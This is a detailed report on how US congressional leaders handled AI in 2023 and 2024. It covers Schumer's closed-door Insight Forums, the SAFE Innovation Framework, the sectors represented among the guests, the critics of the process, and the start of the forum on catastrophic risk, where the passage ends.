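# Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the House AI Task Force: How Congressional Leaders Handled AI in 2023 and 2024

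## How congressional leaders took up AI in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the leaders of both chambers of the US Congress handled artificial intelligence (AI) through special processes they created outside the committees that normally write federal law. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, formed the AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group held nine closed-door sessions with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums, and published a 31-page policy roadmap on 15 May 2024. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a 24-member Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024. It delivered a long report that December.

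Both documents contain nonbinding recommendations. Critics charge that the leaders put innovation first and that their processes pushed aside the legislators who wanted binding limits on the most dangerous systems. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on how much influence those legislators would have had under ordinary procedure.

### How a bill moves through Congress

Any member can introduce a bill, but committees receive far more bills than they can take up. In the House, the Speaker, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian, sends each bill to every committee with authority over part of its subject. In the Senate, a bill usually goes only to the committee that handles its main subject. The committees with authority over a bill are called its committees of jurisdiction. Each committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, then chooses which bills the committee will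 act on.

The chair may call a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly and members take turns asking questions. A bill can advance without a hearing, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The markup matters more than the hearing. At this meeting, committee members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to report the bill, which means recommending it to the whole chamber.

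After a committee reports a bill, it still needs floor time, which the House and Senate allocate quite differently. House majority leaders can schedule a bill under a fast procedure, with 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, if they expect two-thirds of those voting to support it. Otherwise, they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to write terms of debate for the bill. A Speaker with a united party can therefore decide most of what the House votes on.

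The Senate majority leader has weaker tools. He schedules floor business, and the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders* explains that he can offer amendments first because the presiding officer calls on him before any other senator. But bringing up a disputed bill generally takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, and so does ending debate on it. Schumer could keep a bill off the floor fairly easily, but with 51 seats in his caucus in 2023, he could not pass a disputed one without Republican votes.

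Committee chairs and party leaders share agenda control, the power to decide which proposals get hearings, votes and floor time. Senators who hold neither kind of post can get around them by offering amendments unrelated to the bill under debate, which Senate rules mostly allow. House members rarely have that option, because their amendments must fit the subject of the bill and the Rules Committee can bar floor amendments altogether.

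### What a task force can and cannot do

A standing committee is permanent, gets its jurisdiction from the chamber's rules, and can report bills. For a subject that cuts across several committees, a chamber can also create a select committee by resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) notes that select committees sometimes consider bills as well as conduct studies. AI affects many areas, including medicine, defense, copyright and elections, so a select committee was an option, but the leaders of both chambers chose less formal arrangements.

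Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, explains why members of Congress like informal groups. Members can start one without passing legislation or changing any rule, limit who belongs, and use it to coordinate on issues where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. Eckman also notes a standing complaint that these groups compete with the formal committees. However, informal groups cannot report a bill, because only a full committee can do that.

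An informal group is about as strong as the leader behind it, and in the House such groups have sometimes been very strong. *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek 1999) traces the modern practice to Thomas O'Neill, Speaker from 1977 to 1987, whose task forces drafted legislation and built support for it. By 1991 several committee chairs objected. "This task force disease has become contagious," said Dan Rostenkowski, chair of the Ways and Means Committee. House Democrats then adopted a party rule that gave committees of jurisdiction at least five legislative days to review any measure from a leadership task force. Newt Gingrich, Republican Speaker from 1995, went further and chose eight members to draft a sensitive Medicare bill outside the normal committee channels. Oleszek judged that task forces usually weaken the prerogatives of committees and their chairs, though he saw a place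 for them on problems that don't fall under a single committee's jurisdiction.

Formally, the AI groups only made recommendations and left the drafting to committees. Neither bypassed a committee chair by writing a bill and taking it to the floor, so the Gingrich comparison is a poor fit. The groups may still have influenced committees, because a chair who will later need floor time has some reason to care what the majority leader regards as the consensus.

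### How catastrophic risk reached Congress

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. This could happen if someone misused an AI system, for instance to design a pathogen, or if people could no longer correct a system's behavior or shut it down. Some researchers had worried about this for years, but the subject was new to most of Congress in the spring of 2023.

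OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath before the Senate and asked Congress to regulate AI.

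Two weeks later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Other signatories included the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who became co-chair of the House task force the following year. The organizers deliberately kept the text short. In their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

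Schumer's group already existed by then. The four senators first met in his office on 17 May, the day after Altman testified, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. But in April Schumer had promised bipartisan AI legislation, and the other three had agreed to join before the testimony, so neither Altman nor the extinction statement prompted the group to form.

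The group's four members differed in how they talked about danger. Young was concerned from early on about a specific catastrophe caused by misuse. He told Bloomberg Government that one of the scariest things he had learned was how AI could help someone build a lethal biological weapon, and he gave this as a reason for regulation. Rounds, discussing three closed briefings the group held for senators over the summer, wanted his colleagues to see that AI was "not a boogeyman" but a machine that people program.

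They also had a model for success in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which promoted American semiconductor manufacturing and drew much of its support from fear of falling behind China. Schumer hoped to repeat that success with AI, and Young had been his chief Republican negotiator on the bill. Heinrich, an engineer, had founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and Rounds had worked for years on military cybersecurity. The group was knowledgeable and already had a strong interest in American competitiveness.

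### The SAFE Innovation Framework

Schumer's first outline, in April 2023, had four guardrails labelled "Who", "Where", "How" and "Protect", according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). None of the labels mentioned innovation, but the word was in the title of the SAFE Innovation Framework, which Schumer presented on 21 June in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He released a one-page text of the framework the same day.

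SAFE stands for Security, Accountability, Foundations and Explain (Schumer said "Explainability" in the speech). Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries and domestic rogue groups, and also protecting workers from losing their jobs to it. Accountability covered bias, harm to children, copyright and legal liability. Foundations referred to democratic values, and especially to elections, because Schumer feared that fabricated footage of candidates could discredit a vote as early as 2024. Explainability meant that ordinary users should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer rather than another. He called this perhaps the greatest challenge, because even experts often cannot explain a system's answers.

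Innovation dominated the speech, although it has no letter in the SAFE acronym. In the prepared version, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer twice called innovation the "north star". He described the first issue for Congress as "encouraging, not stifling, innovation" and summarized the plan as "Innovation first, with Security, Accountability, Foundations, Explainability."

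His main argument for safety was also about innovation. If people think companies are developing AI unsafely, he reasoned, their distrust will slow or even halt the technology, so innovation itself needs guardrails. When his host asked how he had arrived at the framework, he said he had chosen this balance so that the public would not "pull back" and reject AI as too dangerous (CSIS, 2023). Readers worried about extinction will find this argument odd, because it is about public confidence, and the public can be confident in a system that is unsafe.

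Schumer listed "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the real dangers of AI, and he included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in his forum topics. He warned that companies might not adopt guardrails if their competitors did not have to. The pressing harms in the one-page text that Senate Democrats released are job displacement, misuse by adversaries and other bad actors, disinformation and bias. The text does not mention extinction or loss of control, although Schumer added that his list of policy objectives was not comprehensive.

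### Why Schumer thought hearings were not enough

Schumer said Congress needed a new process because AI was changing at nearly exponential speed, there was little past legislation on it to build on, and experts were not even sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He also disliked the format of hearings, in which opening statements are followed by five minutes of questions from each member, often on unrelated points. He argued that by the time Congress acted that way, AI would have turned into something new. At an event in New York in July, he said he instead wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators and their staffs "just listen", VentureBeat reported.

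Schumer said at CSIS that the committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy and that the forums could not replace their work. Axios (2023) reported the same day that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation. Schumer named five of those chairs, Maria Cantwell, Gary Peters, Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and Dick Durbin, and had already asked them to look for common ground with their Republican counterparts. He also asked for help from senators who had spoken out on AI, including Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who became two of the leading risk champions, meaning legislators who propose binding federal rules aimed at catastrophic risk.

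Schumer's complaint about hearings is reasonable, since five-minute rounds are a bad way to learn a technical subject. But bills do not take shape in hearings, and a committee can skip them. The slow and contested parts of legislating are markup and the search for 60 votes, and expert discussion shortens them only if it produces agreement that senators would not otherwise have reached. Schumer was betting that the forums would lead to such agreement. Asked at CSIS when legislation would come, he said it would take months, not years. When the last two forums ended on 6 December 2023, the group still had no bill. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in," Rounds told reporters, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

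### What "innovation-first" means

We need a stricter definition of Schumer's phrase to test a process against it. An innovation-first process ranks promoting AI above restraining it in three places a reader can check.

The most visible sign is the order of its stated aims. Nearly every AI policy document mentions both benefits and dangers, so the difference lies in which is the goal and which is a condition on reaching it.

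Proposals to promote AI and proposals to restrain it can also differ in firmness. The roadmap's spending target of $32 billion a year is firm because anyone can later check whether Congress met it, while a request that committees consider a possible rule is soft. If a document is firm about promotion and soft about restraint, that difference is a better guide to its priorities than its preamble.

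The third test is who bears the burden of proof when evidence is uncertain. Either the person who wants a limit must first show harm, or the developer must first show that a system is safe. The choice matters much more for a catastrophe than for biased hiring software. Courts and agencies can observe the damage from biased software and correct it, but a rule that waits for proof of harm may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

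These tests also separate an innovation-first approach from three others that people easily confuse with it.

| Approach | Stated aims | Proposals | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory | Promotion, with existing rules as the obstacle | Firm on repeal, opposed to new limits | Anyone who defends a rule |
| Innovation-first | Promotion leads, guardrails are a condition | Firmer on promotion than on restraint | Anyone who proposes a new limit |
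| Balanced | Neither leads | About equally firm on both | Varies with the harm |
| Safety-first | Restraint leads | Firm limits, with promotion inside them | The developer |

The pause letter clearly took a safety-first approach by asking labs to stop, whatever benefits the next model might bring. Schumer's framework was neither safety-first in this sense nor deregulatory. From the free-market side, the R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* criticized it as a move toward "permission slip regulation", despite Schumer's talk of humility and innovation.

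Schumer's own words put innovation first, although there is some case for calling the framework "balanced." Crowell & Moring's *SAFE Innovation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's note to clients, presents the framework as resting on two pillars, safety and innovation. The one-page text gives this reading some support, since innovation comes last among its five numbered objectives, but that order probably means little because the first four spell the acronym. In the sentence just above the list, Schumer put investment in American ingenuity and innovation leadership ahead of workers, national security and responsible deployment. In the speech he ranked the aims outright, with innovation as the north star, and "innovation first" is hard to read any other way.

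The SAFE framework passes the first test, clearly in the speech and less clearly in the written framework. Shortly before the roadmap came out in 2024, Schumer was still calling innovation the north star and saying that guardrails could not stand in its way. House leaders similarly put innovation before guardrails when they created their task force. According to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, its purpose was to explore how America could keep leading the world in AI innovation "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate".

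In June 2023 there was little to measure on the other two tests. The framework contained no legislative text, as an analysis in Law360 pointed out, and the few specifics were mixed. Perhaps the most definite demand in Schumer's speech was that Congress require companies to build systems that can explain their answers to users. He also ruled out forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, which he thought would stifle innovation and help adversaries. On whether Washington should spend money to encourage innovation, he only asked questions, including whether such intervention was necessary at all. At this stage, "innovation-first" described a stated priority that did not yet have firm proposals behind it.

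### Chronology, April 2023 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Schumer promises bipartisan AI legislation and outlines four guardrails |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before the Senate |
| 17 May 2023 | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young meet as a group for the first time |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 21 June 2023 | Schumer presents the SAFE Innovation Framework at CSIS |
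| Summer 2023 | The four senators hold three closed briefings on AI for their colleagues |
| 13 September 2023 | The first Insight Forum takes place |
| 6 December 2023 | The eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, and the ninth, on national security, end the series |
| February 2024 | Johnson and Jeffries announce the House task force and appoint twelve members each |
| 15 May 2024 | The AI Working Group publishes its roadmap |
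| 17 December 2024 | The House task force delivers its report |

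## The closed-door forums: who attended, who could speak and what was published

Schumer's rules for the Insight Forums annoyed some senators before the first guest spoke, because most senators would not be allowed to speak and nobody outside the room could watch.

### How a forum worked

The four members of the AI Working Group hosted the forums and drew up the guest lists. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that all 100 senators were invited to the first forum, but not the public. Reporters could enter only at the start. One reporter told NPR Illinois (2023) that the guests sat at a long table facing rows of seats for senators.

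The day had two three-hour sessions separated by a lunch break. Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that, under the plan, Schumer would moderate the morning with all 22 principal guests, and Rounds would moderate the afternoon, when some executives would leave and send deputies. Each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, and then the hosts led a discussion.

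Only the hosts could question the guests. A schedule that Axios obtained described the forums as "a dialogue between experts", and other senators could not make remarks. NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* reported that they could submit questions in writing.

Later forums were much shorter. The second lasted three hours. By November the hosts had settled on two one-hour halves, each led by two hosts (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Sixth AI Insight Forum*). Schumer had said after the first forum that later ones could be public, according to Axios (2023), but they stayed closed. The ban on questions from other senators apparently remained, since they were still complaining about it in April 2024.

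Schumer's office published written statements from the guests. Its *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, lists all 21 participants. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a list of participants and a one-paragraph summary of each forum at the back of its roadmap. The summaries attribute views to "some participants" or "many participants" without naming anyone. The hosts did not publish transcripts, so outsiders can read what guests planned to say but not how they answered challenges.

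### What a public hearing would have added

| | Public committee hearing | Insight Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Usually a few witnesses | 15 to 22 principal guests |
| Oath | The chair can require one, as with Altman in May 2023 | No sworn testimony |
| Who asks questions | Every committee member, usually for five minutes | The four hosts |
| Press and public | Normally free to watch | No access after the opening |
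| Record | Written testimony and a transcript of questions and answers | Written statements and an unattributed summary |
| Next step | The same committee can mark up a bill | The hosts pass their conclusions to committees |

The missing oath probably mattered less than the lack of a transcript and of questions from members, because most guests were giving opinions about policy rather than evidence about facts. At a hearing, a senator who wants companies to obtain licenses for powerful AI systems can ask a chief executive whether he would accept that rule. If his company later lobbies against the rule, the senator can quote his answer. The forum rules gave senators outside the group of four no such opportunity.

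An advantage of the forums was that guests could answer one another. A hearing rarely lets a union president, a civil rights lawyer and the heads of several rival companies argue at one table. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* accepted that lawmakers sometimes need to just listen, but it also said that prepared remarks had limits and that senators should ask questions.

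Congress also continued to hold ordinary hearings. It had held more than a dozen on AI by September 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley held a public one, with a full transcript, the day before the first forum. Senators could still seek sworn answers in their own committees if the executives agreed to come or the committee was willing to compel them.

### The first forum, 13 September 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first forum, as did the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir. Jack Clark represented Anthropic, and Clément Delangue represented Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* printed the full guest list of 22 names.

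Nine of those guests came from outside business. Three led unions: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía ran civil rights organizations, and Tristan Harris and Rumman Chowdhury ran technology nonprofits. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, attended as chair of a think tank on technology and national security. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic.

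More than 60 senators attended, by Schumer's count. Miller, who tracked the series for Tech Policy Press, put the number above 65.

Most of what the public knows about the discussion comes from attendees who described it as they left. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that Musk and Schmidt raised existential risks and that Zuckerberg brought up the choice between closed and open-source AI models. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licensing rules that some other companies favored. Raji tried to draw attention to harms already happening. The group also discussed whether to create a new agency for AI and how to stay ahead of China. In the afternoon, they discussed health care and lost jobs, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

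In a widely reported moment, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. "So that gives us a message here that we have to try to act," he told reporters (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

The vote was weak evidence of agreement, because the question was too broad to reveal disagreements. Krishna could raise his hand and still oppose licenses, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia could raise his despite having planned to tell senators to look at existing laws before passing new ones. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who did not attend, found the result unsurprising for another reason. He said big companies favor regulation "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators". Senators would have learned much more by asking about licensing or mandatory safety tests.

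The hosts' description of this agreement also changed. On the day of the forum, Schumer said the guests agreed that government must regulate, and he suggested that government effort was needed "maybe even more" for guardrails than for beneficial uses of AI. Eight months later, the roadmap said the guests had agreed that government had a role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". The roadmap named innovation before guardrails, which fits the first test of an innovation-first process.

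Schumer's own language varied. On 13 September, he described a balanced approach, "prioritizing both innovation and safety", in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. By the time of the second forum, he was again calling innovation "our north star for AI" in remarks to the Senate (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*).

Schumer told reporters that a guest at the first forum had asked for $32 billion for "transformational innovation", by which Schumer meant uses of AI such as curing cancer and feeding the hungry. That amount matches a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. The figure later became the roadmap's annual spending target.

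### The other forums

**Innovation (24 October).** The guests included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published a manifesto hostile to AI regulation, and Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Miller that the tension over regulation was visible but did not seem insurmountable. According to the roadmap, however, all the guests agreed that federal spending on AI research should reach at least $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. Many of them worked at companies and universities that could expect to benefit from this spending.

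**Workforce (1 November, morning).** Five of the fifteen guests came from unions. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United called on Congress to make employers prove that AI tools are safe and equitable. The roadmap's summary of this forum covers training and consulting workers, but not her proposal.

**High-impact uses (1 November, afternoon).** The subjects included lending, housing, hiring and health care. The most controversial guest was Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable share of the time. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued that some AI products sold for important decisions do not work for anyone, which is a separate problem from bias.

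**Elections and democracy (8 November).** Guests mostly discussed faked images and voices, and whether labels on AI-generated content would help. With an Adobe executive present, Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League raised reports that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Hamas war. She said that Adobe had labeled the images, but that labels do not stop all the harm once people share them online.

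At the 8 November forum on privacy and liability, the guests largely agreed that AI legislation must include privacy rules. They argued more about Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and whether it should cover text a chatbot writes.

At the 29 November forum on transparency and copyright, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right to control one's own voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, wanted stronger free-speech protections before it would support a bill creating that right. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University made one of the most specific proposals of the series, that the law should bar models nobody can interpret from high-stakes decisions unless an interpretable model would be less accurate.

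**National security (6 December).** The ninth and last forum took place later the same day as the eighth, which covered doomsday scenarios. Schumer referred to China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, and he directed his first few questions to Schmidt. Guests agreed that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries. When industry guests urged the government to make "big bets" on AI, Matthew Biggs, president of a union of federal engineers and technicians, objected that this meant spending billions of taxpayer dollars and needed strict oversight.

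Far fewer senators came to these sessions than to the first. On 1 November many were voting on a spending package, and the audience was mostly staff. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reports an estimate by one speaker at that afternoon's forum that ten senators besides the hosts came at some point. Miller lists eleven senators who attended part of at least one forum on 8 November, five on 29 November and five at the national security session.

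These lists include Cantwell, Durbin, Klobuchar and Warner, four of the five chairs Schumer had asked to find common ground with Republicans. Apart from the hosts, the only Republican listed is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Republican staff may well have attended, but the lists do not show that the forums brought many senators from both parties together after the first day.

The shorter sessions also limited how deep the discussion could go, so by November the forums had much the same problem as the five-minute rounds that Schumer disliked. The forum on high-impact uses gave sixteen guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if nobody else spoke. Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity in technology, said she had no time to raise her hand again on bias in lending.

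### Counting the participants by sector

Published totals for the series differ. The senators' roadmap refers to "more than 150 experts", while *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives 165 guests. The roadmap's appendix has 174 entries. The nine entries beyond Lazzaro's total are colleagues of the first forum's 22 principal guests, such as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Meta's Nick Clegg.

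Miller reported that only two speakers came more than once, but the appendix lists five: Schmidt, Alex Karp of Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Ylli Bajraktari of Schmidt's think tank and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO. Counting each person once, the nine forums had 169 participants.

The table sorts all 174 entries by the affiliation listed in the appendix. "Business" includes investors, trade associations, consultancies and law firms. Policy institutes based at universities count as think tanks. "Other" covers state election officials, former public officials and people who attended as individuals.

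| Forum | Entries | Business | Unions | Academia | Civil society and think tanks | Other | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 61% |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 38% |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 27% |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 56% |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 28% |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 25% |
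| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 41% |
| 9. National security | 21 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 48% |
| **All nine** | **174** | **76** | **16** | **20** | **55** | **7** | **44%** |

Business accounted for 61% of the entries at the first forum and 40% across the other eight. Without the nine extra colleagues, the first figure is 59%, or 13 of the 22 principal guests. Academia changed more, from one person at the first forum to 19 entries across the others.

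The shift was uneven, though, as business again had a majority at the forums on high-impact uses and on copyright. At the copyright forum, that majority included broadcasters, news publishers and a record company, whose interests often clash with those of the firms there that build or use AI.

The 48% business share understates how unbalanced the national security forum was. Its think tank guests included Schmidt and two people from a defense policy institute. If Schmidt counts as business because of his years at Google, business had 11 of the 21 seats. Miller called it perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums, with two civil liberties groups and one union among many technology and defense companies.

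A head count of guests also does not account for how many senators heard them. More than 60 senators watched the forum with the highest share of business guests, while at most eleven, besides the hosts, attended the privacy forum, which had the lowest share. The typical senator attended only one forum, the morning session with Musk and Zuckerberg.

### The dispute over secrecy and silence

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and was one of its loudest critics. Before it began, she called it a chance for technology companies "to lobby Congress without anybody to push back against them". On the day, she told reporters she did not understand why the hosts had shut out the press, and complained that senators had to "sit there and ask no questions", according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023).

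Hawley refused to attend. He called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and objected that Congress had invited monopolists to explain how to help them make more money, then closed the meeting to the public. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that he wanted the chief executives to testify in open hearings. Had he attended, the rules would have kept him, one of the Senate's main supporters of AI licensing, from asking the companies about it.

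Other Republicans stayed away too. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared the event to lawmakers meeting beer distributors to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans*. Graham and Warren had introduced a bill that included licensing for AI. The critics included several senators who wanted stronger rules, but also Rubio, who worried that licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage.

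Outside groups objected to the secrecy and the guest list. In June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had already written to Schumer about the closed briefings he was holding for senators, arguing that Congress should work in public. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, another policy research group, estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more human rights organizations included. Even Delangue, who was invited, warned that the list might not be "the most representative and inclusive".

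The hosts defended closing the forums mainly by arguing that guests could speak more freely. Rounds said some guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors, according to MeriTalk's *Senate AI Caucus Co-Chairs Preview Closed-Door AI Forum*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later spoke at the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private but that nobody is then accountable for what they say.

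Closing the doors probably did little to make the opening statements more candid. IBM had sent reporters a preview of Krishna's remarks, a source had told Axios what Huang would say, and several guests repeated their points to the press outside. The case for privacy is stronger for the discussions that followed. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that no senator was trying to create a television moment, that the questions were well informed and that about 80 staff members were taking notes. Outsiders cannot check his account without a transcript.

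The wish for candor also does not explain why other senators could not ask questions, since they could have asked them behind closed doors. Lack of time is a better explanation for the first forum, where 60 senators taking the usual five minutes each would have used five of the six hours. It was a much weaker reason by December, when five senators besides the hosts attended the national security forum and would have needed only 25 minutes in total.

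Some guests thought the guest lists improved. Raji felt the organizers had taken care to make even the first forum as balanced as possible. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who spoke at the fourth, was unhappy that the first and most visible session had not been balanced but glad that later ones brought in more diverse voices. Capps said that by the end "there were a lot of folks who do real work". The counts mostly support them, with exceptions such as the national security session.

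At the end of 2023, Axios interviewed a handful of participants and people whose clients had taken part. Most found the forums helpful but could point to few tangible results. Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, who attended the first forum, was disappointed that it had not led to "much more than conversation". Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University, who attended the last, found it hard to tell from lawmakers' questions what they wanted to do.

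In April 2024, while committees were waiting for the roadmap, Axios reported that senators still resented the closed doors and the ban on questions, and that some staff had expected their committees to see more of the document in advance. One source said that basically everyone except the four hosts was "less than pleased with the entire process", and that several committees felt the group was hogging their territory. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had always meant the forums and the roadmap to supplement the ordinary committee process.

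These complaints were anonymous, and committee staff have an interest in protecting their committees' authority. Cantwell, who chaired one of the most important committees, said on the day of the first forum that she did not understand why it was closed, but also that it was speeding up her committee's work. Still, the complaint about delay was specific. Rounds had told Axios that the roadmap might appear as early as March, and a Senate staffer said the wait was using up time for hearings and floor votes. The hosts could not stop a committee from acting before the roadmap was published, but any bill it reported would need floor time from Schumer, who also decided when the roadmap came out.

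## The Senate forum on doomsday scenarios

The hosts devoted the eighth of their nine forums, held on the morning of 6 December 2023, to the danger of catastrophe. They billed it as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, published five months later, listed the session under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", but the senators still mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, among the concerns that had brought them together.

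Seventeen guests spent an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. Miller described the room as more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff. Few senators came, compared with more than 60 at the first forum. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats, as attending any part of the session.

### The seventeen guests

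Seven guests came from business. Two worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The other five came from a robot maker (Boston Dynamics), a voice security company (Pindrop), a biosecurity consultancy (Gryphon Scientific) and two investment firms (Andreessen Horowitz and AI Fund). Four guests worked at universities and six at nonprofits, think tanks or the AFL-CIO.

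The table sorts all seventeen by employer. It also sorts twelve of them by the views they gave in written statements or interviews.

| View of catastrophic risk | Business | Universities | Nonprofits, think tanks and unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a serious risk and the law should restrain developers | None | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) | Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
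| Catastrophe is a serious risk; describes company safeguards | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI) | None | None |
| Focuses on biological misuse and wants better measurement | Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific) | Alexander Titus (Southern California) | None |
| Present harms should come first | None | None | Janet Haven (Data & Society), Okezue Bell (Fidutam) |
| Extinction fears are exaggerated or unproven | Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz) | None | Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) |
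| Sorted by employer only | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) | Renée Cummings (Virginia) | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO), Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |

### Schumer's opening question

Schumer began by asking each guest for a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will be disastrous for humanity, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, one guest called the exercise "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

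Bourgon, whose institute (MIRI) studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, told Miller that his p(doom) was in the double digits. He saw little use in a more exact figure. He considered the risk unacceptably high whether it matched the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%).

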